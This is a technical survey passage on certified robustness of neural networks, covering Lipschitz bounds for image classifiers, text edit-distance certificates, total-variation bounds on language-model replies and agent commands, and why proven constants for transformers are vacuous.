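This guarantee requires a flat scene, a camera with known lens distortion, and nothing that blocks the view as the camera moves. If the camera turns without changing position, the scene doesn't have to be flat. The user must also decide how to fill in areas that the original photograph didn't show, such as with black. Engineers can check most of these assumptions for a runway or a traffic sign, but they can't check the assumption that two images look the same to a person. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) extends the approach to controllers that see several objects, each of which may undergo several transformations. The guarantee then also depends on having the right list of objects and transformations.

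### Certificates that depend on another network

No formula exists for changes such as snowfall or a different facial expression. Some researchers use a generative model, which produces images from short lists of numbers, and certify a classifier on the images along a path between two such lists. The guarantee assumes that these images show only the intended change. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) points out that the generative model also needs enough training data for each kind of change.

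They avoid the need for extra data by using CLIP, which turns images and captions into vectors of length 1, called embeddings, and compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. To classify a photograph, it picks the class whose caption has the most similar embedding. Yang and colleagues describe a change with two captions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The two caption embeddings define a plane. The method rotates the part of the image embedding that lies in this plane from the first caption towards the second, and leaves the rest unchanged. If φ is the angle, the difference between the scores of any two classes has the form

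A · cos φ + B · sin φ + C

where A, B and C are known numbers. Solving for the angles at which this is zero gives every point where the prediction can change. For one picture of a gyoza, a kind of dumpling, the answer stays the same for 77 percent of the way to "triangular" and then becomes "samosa".

This calculation is exact, but it assumes that moving an embedding towards a caption corresponds to changing the image in the way the caption describes. Yang and colleagues tested this assumption on real photographs by comparing the share of the path on which the prediction stayed the same with the share on a path fitted to actual images. The average difference ranged from zero to 26.8 percentage points and was largest for aircraft seen from different viewpoints. The test isn't fully independent, because CLIP put the photographs in order. Salvatore and colleagues had already found static that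 CLIP matches to captions better than it matches real photographs to them, so an image can be close to a caption without showing what the caption describes.

Yang and colleagues assume that the embeddings of a matching image and caption are at most δ apart. They certify a prediction if its lead over every other class exceeds δ times the distance between the caption embeddings of the predicted class and that other class. This is a Lipschitz margin argument inside the embedding space. They chose the values of δ they tested and did not measure how far the embeddings of real images are from those of their captions.

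For an ordinary photograph and its caption, the required δ appears too large. A cosine similarity of 0.3, which is typical of CLIP, corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2 · 0.3), or 1.18. Because the image embedding has length 1, one class's lead over another cannot exceed the distance between their caption embeddings. The condition therefore cannot hold when δ is above 1, and the method certifies nothing. A useful guarantee needs either a smaller gap between images and captions or a weaker assumption about that gap.

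Perceptual metrics instead measure the distance between images with a network trained to match people's judgements of similarity. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that metrics such as LPIPS and DreamSim match those judgements better than pixel distances do, but are vulnerable to adversarial changes. One response, LipSim, trains a 1-Lipschitz network to approximate DreamSim, which makes certificates possible.

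Such a network turns an image x into a vector φ(x), and the perceptual distance between two images is ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖. If φ is 1-Lipschitz, this distance is never larger than the Euclidean distance between the pixels. A certified radius r in perceptual distance therefore covers every image within pixel distance r, and may also cover harmless changes with a much larger pixel distance, such as brightening.

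The new assumption is that images close together in perceptual distance look alike. The Lipschitz bound can't establish this, because it limits how large the perceptual distance can be but not how small. For example, a φ that gives every image the same vector is 1-Lipschitz, and every certificate based on it would cover every image. Ruling out excessive invariance would require proving a lower bound on the perceptual distance between images of different classes, and that proof requires knowing which images differ in class.

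## Text, tokens and actions

Any list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 is a CIFAR-10 image, even if it shows only static, so every point between two images is also an image. Text has no such in-between points. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up an embedding vector for each. The point halfway between the embeddings of "cat" and "dog" doesn't stand for any word. A norm can still measure the distance between embeddings, and a verifier can certify a ball around an embedded sentence, but the ball covers a real edit only if it reaches another token's embedding.

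### Balls around embeddings

Current certified balls are much too small for that. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certified two small language models against any change of up to 0.002 in each number of the embedded input. For BERT-tiny, which judged whether sentences from film reviews were favourable, they certified the answer for 95 of 100 sentences. For GPT-2, they certified the most likely next token for 20 of 50 inputs. (The method estimates some error terms from samples and adds a safety factor, so these certificates fall slightly short of proofs.)

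BERT-tiny has 30,522 tokens, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106 in the same norm. Even the closest pair is 0.030 apart, which is 15 times the certified radius. Each certified ball for BERT-tiny therefore contains only the original text, so a user learns no more from the certificate than from running the model once on that text.

A larger radius would not solve the problem. *LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scaled the embeddings of eight language models to length 1 and compared 4,096 tokens from each model with the rest of its vocabulary. In Qwen3-8B, the median token's nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity of 0.21, which corresponds to a distance of 1.26. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.32 and 1.17. Unrelated tokens are hardly any further away. In Qwen3-8B, 99.9 percent of pairs had a similarity between −0.1 and 0.1, so they were between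 1.34 and 1.48 apart. A ball around a typical Qwen3-8B token therefore contains no other token at radius 1.25 but nearly the whole vocabulary at radius 1.49.

Replacing a token with the nearest one in embedding space isn't always harmless. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) looked for the single-token swaps that moved embedded film reviews the least. Most replaced punctuation marks or numbers. A changed number in a prescription could be dangerous.

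Inserting a word can also move a text much further than replacing one. Replacing k tokens changes only k of the vectors, and *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) uses this to link edits to Euclidean distance. If each replacement moves its vector by 1.4, the whole text moves by 1.4 · √k, so a certified radius of 2.8 would cover four replacements. But a word inserted at the start pushes every later token along by one place, just as shifting a photograph by one pixel moves the whole image. In a text of 100 tokens, nearly all the vectors change, and the text moves by about 14.

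Researchers use embedding balls largely because they are convenient. Finding the worst possible text is a combinatorial search, which *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) describes as too computationally demanding to repeat throughout training. Changing the embeddings directly takes much less computation, but the changes need not correspond to any edit of the text. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), mapping each altered vector back to the nearest token recovered the original text every time. Such changes may still be useful for training. A certificate for an embedding ball protects against attackers who can feed vectors directly into the model, but attackers with that access can usually change the weights too.

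Another kind of embedding turns a whole sentence into one vector, ideally placing sentences with similar meanings close together. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on recognising medical queries and on recognising questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, which the law may require a chatbot to answer truthfully. They drew a cube around each sentence's vector and used a verifier to check whether a small classifier gave every point in the cube the right class. They then altered the sentences with typos, changed words and, for the medical queries, machine-written rewordings, and counted how many of the altered sentences' vectors landed in any cube.

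| Sentences | Half the cube's width | Cubes verified (%) | Altered sentences inside a cube (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical queries | 0.005 | 97.86 | 0.09 |
| Medical queries | 0.05 | 5.00 | 28.49 |
| Questions about robots | 0.005 | 88.67 | 1.95 |
| Questions about robots | 0.05 | 0.00 | 38.47 |

Only ten of 11,209 altered medical queries fell inside the small cubes. Casadio and colleagues call such results "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". They got better results by fitting a box around each sentence and several machine-written rewordings of it. For medical queries, the verifier succeeded on 50 percent of these boxes and 5 percent of the larger cubes, even though the average box had about 200 times the volume.

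This method depends on the rewordings keeping the original meaning. The chatbot Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about identity. If a verified box contains the embedding of that sentence, the classifier is guaranteed to misclassify it. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the much larger network that produces the embeddings.

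### Counting edits

The usual replacement for a norm is the Levenshtein (edit) distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. For example, "cat" and "cart" are 1 apart. The distance works for texts of different lengths, and every text within a given distance is a real input.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) shows how to bound a text classifier's Lipschitz constant in this distance. The method, LipsLev, applies to convolutional networks that read text one character at a time. Such a network looks up a vector for each character, slides a window of, say, ten characters along the text, and computes a new vector at each position. It then adds up the new vectors and turns the sum into one score per class.

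Levenshtein distance compares characters, but the layers in between produce sequences of real vectors. For these, Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the ERP distance, which lines up two sequences and adds the distance between each matched pair of vectors to the length of each unmatched vector. The cheapest alignment gives the distance. The bound then has three factors:

- One edit moves the sequence of character vectors by at most M(E), which is the greatest length of any character's vector or the greatest distance between two of them, whichever is larger.
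- Each character falls in ten overlapping windows, once in each position. The convolution can therefore multiply the distance by at most M(K), the sum of the norms of the ten matrices that it applies at those positions.
- The last layer multiplies the distance by at most ‖w_y − w_j‖, where w_y and w_j are the weights for the two classes being compared.

The product of these factors, G, limits how much one edit can change the lead of class y over class j. The certified radius is the smallest value of the lead divided by G across all rival classes j, rounded down. If G is 1 and the smallest lead is 2.6, the radius is 2, so no two edits can change the answer. The formula has no factor of √2 because G directly bounds the change in the lead.

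LipsLev divides each layer by its own Lipschitz constant during training, which keeps G at or below 1. The best of these networks correctly classified 74.80 percent of the unaltered texts in AG-News, a collection of short news items sorted by topic.

| Character edits | Correct under attack (%) | Correct for every possible edit (%) | Proved correct by LipsLev (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.20 | 62.07 | 38.80 |
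| 2 | 46.47 | too many to check | 13.93 |

Exhaustive testing can also prove robustness to one edit, since at most 85,686 texts lie one edit away from any of these news items. It took about 29 seconds per item, compared with a hundredth of a second for LipsLev, but it proved far more. The 23-percentage-point gap is due entirely to the looseness of the Lipschitz bound. For two edits, exhaustive testing could require running the network on billions of texts, so LipsLev's speed becomes valuable.

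On single sentences from film reviews, enforcing the Lipschitz bound lowered a network's accuracy from 87.2 to 66.6 percent and raised the share of verified answers from zero to 7.2 percent. Always giving the same answer would have been right 55.7 percent of the time. LipsLev also doesn't cover transformers, the networks behind current language models, or their tokenizers. Changing one character can alter how a tokenizer splits the surrounding text, so it may change several tokens.

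Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, avoid these restrictions with a form of randomized smoothing. Their method deletes each word with probability p, classifies what is left, and takes a vote over many random deletions. Suppose an attacker replaces r words. With probability p^r, the method deletes all of them, and the classifier sees the same text as it would have without the attack. Each class's share of the vote can therefore change by at most 1 − p^r, and one class's lead over another by at most twice that. The answer is safe if

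lead > 2 · (1 − p^r)

The same condition covers insertions and deletions. The method is demanding, since even a unanimous vote certifies only three word edits if p is 0.8, and six if p is 0.9.

Most news items can still be classified after 80 percent of their words are removed. On AG-News, the method was 93.33 percent accurate, compared with 94.84 percent for an undefended network. The median certified radius was two words, and each certificate holds with 95 percent confidence.

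The two methods count different things, but their results can be compared. One character edit can affect at most two words, for example by removing the space between them, so a radius of two words covers every single-character edit. At least half of the AG-News items had such a radius, and fewer than 7 percent were misclassified. At least 43 percent were therefore both correct and protected against any one-character edit, somewhat more than the 38.80 percent for LipsLev. LipsLev, however, offers certainty and needs only one run of the network instead of thousands.

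Word-level certificates cover enormous numbers of texts. The median AG-News certificate from CERT-ED covers more than four trillion texts. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the text and reports median certified regions with up to 10^30 times as many texts as those from earlier methods. These counts are a weak measure of practical protection, because nearly all of the texts are the original with arbitrary words inserted.

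### The word "not"

"Do share the key" and "Do not share the key" are four character edits or one word edit apart. "Keep the key to yourself and give it to nobody else" means much the same as the second sentence but is 31 characters longer, so it is at least 31 character edits away. Any edit-distance ball around "Do not share the key" that includes this paraphrase also includes the opposite instruction. Tramèr and colleagues found the same defect in norms on images.

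For photographs, the defect doesn't affect small radii, since two images 0.141 apart look identical. For text, no radius is safe everywhere. "The key may now be shared" and "The key may not be shared" differ by one character. A classifier that decides whether a text permits sharing should label them differently, so if it has a certified radius of one edit at either sentence, it is wrong about one of them. Mangal and colleagues argued that any sensible classifier must at least be robust within small norm balls, but this argument doesn't carry over to edits.

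How much this matters depends on the task. Adding "not" to a news item rarely changes its topic, so edit certificates suit AG-News well. Casadio and colleagues count negation among the changes that should not alter the class, because "Are you a robot?" and "Aren't you a robot?" are the same question. Small edits matter more in film reviews. CERT-ED lowered accuracy on them from 93.5 to 88.3 percent, its largest loss on any dataset. Huang and colleagues suggest that a review's verdict may depend on single words such as "not", which random deletion usually removes.

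A distance based on meaning would help if one were available. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing vectors that represent whole texts, so that paraphrases count as close. It also notes that the measured closeness of texts varies between models, particularly in specialised fields. A guarantee stated in such a distance depends on the network that computes the distance, as it does with perceptual metrics for images.

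### From prompt to reply

These certificates are all for classifiers, but a language model's output is text. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the system picks one and appends it to the text. One common rule is to pick the most likely token. If "yes" has a probability of 0.501 and "no" has 0.499, a slight change in the embeddings may reverse their order, and the rest of the reply may then be different too. When two tokens are exactly tied, an arbitrarily small change can decide which is picked, so the reply has no Lipschitz bound as a function of the embeddings. If prompts and replies are both compared by edit distance, there is a bound, but it is trivial. Different prompts are at least 1 token edit apart, and two replies of up to 1,000 tokens are at most 1,000 edits apart, so 1,000 is a valid bound for every model whose replies are limited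 to that length.

The probabilities themselves can change smoothly. To compare the probability distributions P and Q that a model assigns to replies after two different prompts, take the set of replies on whose probability they disagree most:

TV(P, Q) = max over sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

This is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no reply in common. If the probabilities of "yes" and "no" change from 0.501 and 0.499 to 0.499 and 0.501, the distance is only 0.002, even though the most likely answer is now "no".

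Suppose a model is K-Lipschitz in total variation, so that TV(P, Q) is at most K times the distance between the prompts. Then for any set H of harmful replies,

P′(H) ≤ P(H) + K · d(x, x′)

where P and P′ are the distributions for the prompts x and x′. This is a strong kind of guarantee, because nobody has to define harm before the proof. The same K works for every choice of H. However, the bound is useful only if P(H) is known and small for some nearby prompt. It also deals poorly with rare harms. If P(H) is one in a million and K · d is 0.01, the guarantee for the new prompt is only about 1 percent.

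Random deletion provides such a bound for any model. If a system deletes each word of the prompt with probability 0.8 before the model reads it, a one-word edit changes the distribution of entire replies by at most 0.2, however long they are. But "Do share the key" and "Do not share the key" differ by one word, so the probability that the model shares the key differs by at most 0.2 between them. The model therefore disobeys at least one of the two instructions at least 40 percent of the time.

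More generally, if a model reliably obeys both instructions, the total variation distance between its two output distributions is close to 1, so K must be close to 1 per word edit. The pair with "now" and "not" implies the same for character edits. But K = 1 holds for every model, because total variation never exceeds 1 and different prompts are at least one edit apart. We can therefore learn almost nothing about a model that reliably follows instructions from a global bound in edit distance. A local bound at a particular prompt can still be informative, for instance by showing that typos in a harmless question won't produce a harmful answer.

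A small bound on each token doesn't ensure a small bound on the reply. Suppose that changing the prompt alters the next-token distribution by at most 0.001 in total variation, whatever the model has written so far. Adding this up over 1,000 tokens gives a bound of 1, which is uninformative because total variation can't exceed 1. A tighter bound comes from sampling the two replies jointly so that, if they have matched so far, the next token also matches with probability at least 0.999. The bound is then 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 0.63. A model can reach this bound if one prompt creates a 0.001 chance at each token of starting a harmful passage and the other never does, since the probability of harm over the whole reply then differs by about 0.63. Keeping the total below 0.01 would require a bound of about 0.00001 per token. Errors can grow in a similar way over many control steps.

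Limits on ratios work better for rare harms. If the new prompt changes every next-token probability by a factor of at most 1.001, the probability of any 1,000-token reply changes by a factor of at most 1.001^1000, or about 2.7. The same factor applies to any set of such replies, so a harm with a probability of one in a million stays below three in a million. This guarantee holds if each token's score, before conversion to a probability, changes by at most about 0.0005. That is a demanding condition, and the factor still grows quickly with length, reaching about 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. This calculation also leaves open how small a bound can be proved for a transformer.

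### From reply to action

AI agents act by writing commands that a computer carries out. A command to delete the folder "/projects/2025" may remove an old archive, but changing one character to make it "/projects/2026" may delete this year's work. On Linux, "rm -r tmp/*" deletes the contents of a temporary folder. Adding a space before the asterisk, as in "rm -r tmp/ *", deletes the folder itself and almost everything else in the current directory.

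The control proofs for cars and robots included a Lipschitz bound for the dynamics. If a car turns its wheels slightly more, it ends up in a slightly different place. File systems have no useful bound of this kind, because names that differ by one character can refer to unrelated data. A proof that two commands are at most one edit apart therefore doesn't limit the difference between their effects. Conversely, a programmer can rewrite an entire script without changing what it does.

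Total variation avoids this problem because it doesn't measure how different two commands are. For a computer in a given state, a certain set of commands would destroy important data, and the probability that the agent writes one of them rises by at most K · d. But that set changes with the state of the computer. An agent may write the same command on two days and do harm only on the second, because somebody has moved the only copy of a file into the folder it deletes. No limit on changes in the agent's output can rule this out, because the output is the same on both days.

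A small change in an action's probability can also matter a lot if the action would do enough harm. If a wrong deletion would destroy data worth $10 million, a rise of 0.001 in its probability adds $10,000 to the expected loss each time the agent faces that choice.

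## How large the proven constants are in large models

Every guarantee of this kind needs a value for L, and a proven value can be so large that the bound rules out none of the outcomes in doubt. Such a bound is called vacuous, even though it is true. The bounds proved for language models of useful quality are vacuous by a huge factor, but some much larger image networks have bounds that are not vacuous.

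### Two tests for a vacuous bound

The first test multiplies L by the width of the input domain, which is the largest distance between two possible inputs. If the product exceeds the range of the outputs, the bound doesn't limit how much the outputs can vary overall. The second test compares the certified radius with the smallest gap between two inputs that a computer can represent. If the radius is smaller than the gap, the original input is the only one in the certified ball that the computer can represent.

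A risk score could assign each CIFAR-10 image a number between 0 and 1. The images' colour values run from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, so the closest two different images are 1/255 apart. The most distant images, such as all black and all white, are √3072, or about 55.4, apart.

| Proven L | Pairs of images whose scores it restricts |
|---|---|
| below 0.018 | all pairs |
| 0.018 to 255 | only pairs less than 1/L apart |
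| 255 or more | none |

Every function from these images to scores between 0 and 1 has a Lipschitz bound of 255, even one that assigns the scores at random. Proving a bound of 255 therefore gives no information about the network.

A bound that fails only the first test can still be useful. With L = 1, the score may take any value somewhere in the domain, but two images 0.1 apart still have scores within 0.1 of each other, which is enough for a certificate. If a bound fails the second test, it restricts no pair of real inputs. For example, with AlexNet's product bound of about 790,000, the margin would have to be about 4,400 for the certified radius to reach even the nearest other image.

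For text, the relevant gap is the distance between the embeddings of two tokens. By this measure, the certificates for BERT-tiny failed the second test.

### Why attention has no global bound

A transformer uses attention to combine information from different tokens. For each token, the attention layer computes a score for every token in the text, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and returns the weighted average of the tokens' vectors. In dot-product attention, the usual kind, each score is a product of two tokens' vectors. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz bound over all inputs.

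The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. The output for token i is then

f_i = Σ_j P_ij · x_j, with P_ij proportional to exp(a · x_i · x_j)

where a is a fixed number other than zero. If x_i is 0, every score is 0, so all N tokens get the same weight and the output is their plain average. Moving x_i slightly away from 0 shifts the weights towards the tokens on one side. The slope of f_i at that point is a times the variance of the tokens, plus 1/N. The tokens can be as spread out as we like, so the slope has no upper limit.

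With a = 1 and three tokens at 0, s and −s, moving the first token changes its output as follows.

| s | First token moves by | Its output moves by | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 58 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 57.5 | 5,750 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 575 | 575,000 |

The slope grows with s² because attention multiplies inputs by inputs. When the first token moves, its scores change by s times as much, and the weights they control apply to numbers of size s. Softmax, which converts the scores into weights, does not cause this growth. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that softmax's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1/2 in every p-norm, the family that includes the Euclidean and l∞ norms.

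### What bounded inputs restore

If the tokens' vectors can't exceed a certain length R, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, although it depends on R. Ordinary transformers meet this condition because a normalisation layer rescales each vector before attention. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for n tokens the constant is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² · R⁴ · (4n + 1) + n)

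Here A is the matrix that determines the scores, V is the matrix applied to the vectors being averaged, and the norms are largest singular values. For long texts, the bound grows in proportion to √n. For example, if all n tokens put nearly all their weight on the same token, moving that token by 0.01 moves each of the n outputs by about 0.01, so the combined change has a Euclidean length of about 0.01 · √n.

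Castin and colleagues also proved that the constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 for any realistic text length in BERT and GPT-2, if V leaves vectors unchanged. The constant therefore does grow with √n. At 1,000 tokens, the lower limit is about 16, while the upper limit is about 11,000 if ‖A‖ · R² is 100, which is at the low end of what their measurements imply for trained models. Multiplying a bound of 11,000 across twelve layers gives more than 10^48.

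The normalisation layers also contribute a factor to the bound. The common version divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, and Brau and colleagues note that this amplifies changes without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero. Programs usually add a small constant such as 0.00001 to the variance, which caps the amplification at about 316. A chain of 24 such layers could still multiply a product bound by 10^60.

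Kim's group designed L2 attention, which computes scores from the distance between two vectors instead of their dot product. Unlike standard dot-product attention, it has a finite global Lipschitz bound for each text length. For 1,000 tokens and 64 dimensions per attention head, the bound is about 74 multiplied by factors for the weight matrices. The bounds still multiply from layer to layer.

### Residual connections

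Most modern networks add each block's output to its input, so a layer computes x + block(x). *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) states that such a layer has a Lipschitz bound of 1 + L if the block has a bound of L. A layer with a 1-Lipschitz block can therefore double distances, and does if the block returns its input unchanged. A transformer with 24 attention blocks and 24 feed-forward blocks has 48 of these connections.

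| Bound on each block | Bound after 48 residual connections |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 97 |
| 1 | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| 10 | about 10^50 |

The rule doesn't account for direction. If a block returned −x, the layer would output zero for every input and have a Lipschitz constant of 0, but the rule would still give a bound of 2.

With N residual connections, each layer can compute the weighted average (N − 1)/N · x + 1/N · block(x), which keeps the Lipschitz bound at 1 if every block is 1-Lipschitz. If the blocks have bounds above 1, the network's bound grows with each layer again.

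### Transformers trained with an enforced bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) used this weighted average to train language models whose Lipschitz bound holds throughout training. They also removed the normalisation layers, divided the attention scores by the dimension of the vectors instead of its square root, and rescaled the activation function so that it never increases the distance between two inputs. After every training step, they shrank any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a chosen cap to bring it back below the cap. They did this either by dividing the whole matrix by a constant or by shrinking mainly the singular values that were too large. They used the Muon optimiser, which limits how much each step can change a matrix. In tests on small networks, Muon gave lower bounds than the more common AdamW at the same performance.

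Here, the distance between two vectors is the root mean square (RMS) of the differences between their entries. The distance between two texts is the largest distance between their embeddings at any token position. Each embedding has an RMS of at most 1, so no two inputs are more than 2 apart.

The bound is computed in two passes. The first goes through the network and limits how large the activations, the numbers passed between layers, can become. The second limits how much each layer can stretch a distance. A residual connection that gives its block a weight of α multiplies the running bound by at most

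(1 − α) + α · L_block

For a feed-forward block, L_block comes from the product of the block's two weight norms. For an attention block, it also includes the product of two activation norms, which is why the first pass is necessary.

The main experiment used models with 145 million parameters, trained on web text and scored by how often they predicted the next token correctly. LipsFormer, in the table, is an earlier design that uses Lipschitz components but doesn't cap the weights during training.

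| Model | Proven bound | Correct (%) | Training tokens (billions) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | 39.4 | 0.7 | 148,480 |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2 | 0.7 | 14 |
| LipsFormer | 10^130 | 30.1 | 0.7 | 61 |
| Weight norms up to 8 | 10^110 | 36.5 | 0.7 | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10^264 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 performs much worse than the baseline. Its average loss of 5.05 is equivalent to choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. Matching the baseline took a bound of 10^264 and four times as much training text. A model with two million parameters reached 60 percent accuracy with a bound below 2 on the much smaller task of predicting the next character of Shakespeare. Its loss was lower than that of a well-known baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that this baseline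 may not have been carefully tuned.

The exponent of 264 comes mostly from attention. With every weight norm at 16, the first pass's bound on activation size grows about 47-fold with each pair of attention and feed-forward blocks, reaching about 10^20 after twelve pairs. Each layer's attention then contributes the square of that layer's activation bound as a factor in the Lipschitz bound. A rough calculation gives about 10^270 overall, including a factor of about 10^220 from the squared activation bounds.

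The largest activation measured on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, so the worst case the proof allows for is far from what happens on ordinary text. Even with a proof that no activation could exceed 160, the same calculation would still give a bound above 10^100, because the weight norms multiply too.

### What 10^264 excludes

The bound fails the first test because it allows the scores of inputs up to 2 apart to differ by as much as 2 × 10^264. The first pass keeps the activations below about 10^20, which already limits the scores far more tightly, so the Lipschitz bound adds nothing.

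It also fails the second test. If the most likely token's score leads by 100, the certified radius is less than 10^−262. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10^−45, so any two different embeddings stored in that format are much farther apart than the radius. Dividing the scores by 10^264 would make the model 1-Lipschitz but, by the scaling argument, would leave every radius unchanged.

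Even the bound of 10 rules out little for text. In that model the scores have an RMS of at most 8, so two sets of scores can differ by at most 16, but the bound allows a difference of 20 across the full width of the domain. Replacing one token with an unrelated one moves the input by about 1.4 if their embeddings are nearly perpendicular, as they are in larger language models. The bound then allows the scores to change by 14 out of a possible 16. It does restrict an attacker who makes small changes directly to the embeddings.

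Newhouse and colleagues mention AI safety protocols as a possible use for such certificates, citing work on debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. But a bound on a debater's network doesn't establish the Lipschitz condition used in that work.

The figure of 10^264 is an upper bound, so none of this shows that the model is unstable. The true constant is unknown and may be hundreds of orders of magnitude smaller. Newhouse and colleagues say that the small activations suggest the bound is loose, and they mention tighter methods of calculation that they left for future work.

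### Slopes measured on samples

Measuring a network's slope at sampled inputs gives a lower limit on its true Lipschitz constant. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly the loss of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, changes on ordinary text as a token's embedding moves. The slope was below 0.02 for nearly all tokens, but much larger for a few.

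For typical small changes, the model's real sensitivity is probably 0.02, and the huge proven bounds are probably an artefact of the method. But a Lipschitz bound has to hold for the worst input, and typical values are a poor guide to that because a few tokens have steep slopes. The slopes also apply only to the version of the model that was measured. When Xu and colleagues stored the weights with three bits each, the slopes rose noticeably even though the loss barely changed.

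Castin and colleagues found that slopes measured on ordinary text can be well below a layer's steepest. They measured attention layers of BERT and GPT-2 on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news items. The slopes grew roughly with n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, but with √n on inputs constructed to be steep. A 16-fold increase in length therefore roughly doubled the slope on ordinary text but quadrupled it on the constructed inputs. Searching for steep inputs by following the gradient, the standard method, worked poorly, so they had to design the inputs using their theory. An auditor without such a theory could easily underestimate how steep the layer is.

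A sampled slope is most informative when it is close to a proven upper bound, because the true constant must lie between the two. For softmax, Nair gives a pair of inputs with a slope of 0.49999995, just below the proven bound of 1/2. For the CIFAR-10 network built by Leino and colleagues, the steepest slope found was 70 percent of the bound. Nobody has brought the sampled slope and the proven bound close together for a large language model.

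### Image networks with two billion parameters

Size alone doesn't make these bounds vacuous. The LipNeXt image networks of Hu and colleagues have one to two billion parameters, up to 14 times as many as Newhouse's transformers, and a Lipschitz bound of 1. On ImageNet, the largest ones reach a certified robust accuracy of 41.2 percent at a radius of 36/255 and 22.4 percent at a radius of 1. These certificates easily pass the second test, since a radius of 36/255 is 36 times the smallest gap between two different images.

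The bound stays at 1 because nearly every operation preserves distances exactly. Orthogonal matrices mix the numbers at each position in the image. Most image networks mix information between positions with convolutions, which compute weighted sums of neighbouring values. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image and may flip the sign of its values. So they dropped learned convolutions and shifted some of the channels by one position in each layer. The activation function takes the absolute value of some numbers and leaves the rest unchanged, which never increases a distance.

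Extra layers don't make the bound worse. Hu's group tested this on 400 ImageNet classes, with a radius of 1 and the network's width fixed.

| Layers | Correct (%) | Correct and certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.7 | 22.4 |
| 16 | 43.5 | 24.7 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 64 | 47.0 | 26.9 |
| 128 | 47.5 | 26.8 |

Widening the network helped more. Quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network raised the share of images certified from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. On CIFAR-10, however, larger networks were more accurate but eventually certified fewer images, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the dataset's small size. Adding artificially generated images to the training set fixed this.

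### Attention, depth or the task

The very large constants therefore come from loose per-layer bounds multiplied across depth, not from size or depth alone. Loose bounds on 24 residual connections are enough to produce a global bound of 10^264. If each layer has a bound of 1, the global bound is still 1 after 128 layers.

Attention is a more plausible cause. LipNeXt moves information between positions in the same way for every image, whereas in attention the movement depends on the input. This dependence makes attention useful, but it also makes its slope depend on the size of the activations. Attention can have a small bound, as in Newhouse's model with a bound of 10, but that model predicted barely half as many tokens correctly as the baseline. Its weight caps also applied to the feed-forward blocks, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy was due to attention.

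Newer designs haven't closed the gap. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer that is provably 1-Lipschitz in one token, the query, for text of any length, provided the rest of the text stays fixed. In a language model, though, the rest of the text is most of what an attacker could change. Several groups have built Lipschitz-constrained image transformers, including one that uses shifts much as LipNeXt does. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They considered Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

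Predicting the next token does not itself require a huge constant. Suppose the ordinary baseline's scores always lie between −15 and 15, and no two tokens have embeddings closer than 0.5. Any two different texts of the same length are then at least 0.5 apart, and their scores differ by at most 30, so the baseline has a bound of 60 on actual texts. The McShane–Whitney extension turns the baseline into a function that has a bound of 60 on all possible embeddings and gives the same scores on every text, so it predicts the next token exactly as well. We still lack a way to train a network with such a bound and to prove that it has one.

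The training method affects the size of the bound. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small CIFAR-10 networks with different methods. Both were about 45 percent accurate, but one had a bound of 7,619 and the other had a bound of 15.2. Better methods might similarly reduce the bound of 10^264 by many orders of magnitude.

For text, however, even a bound of 60 would be vacuous. It would allow a score to change by 30, its whole range, after replacing one token with its nearest neighbour, 0.5 away. A useful bound would have to be smaller, but a good language model can't have a very small one, because a single word such as "not" must sometimes reverse its answer.

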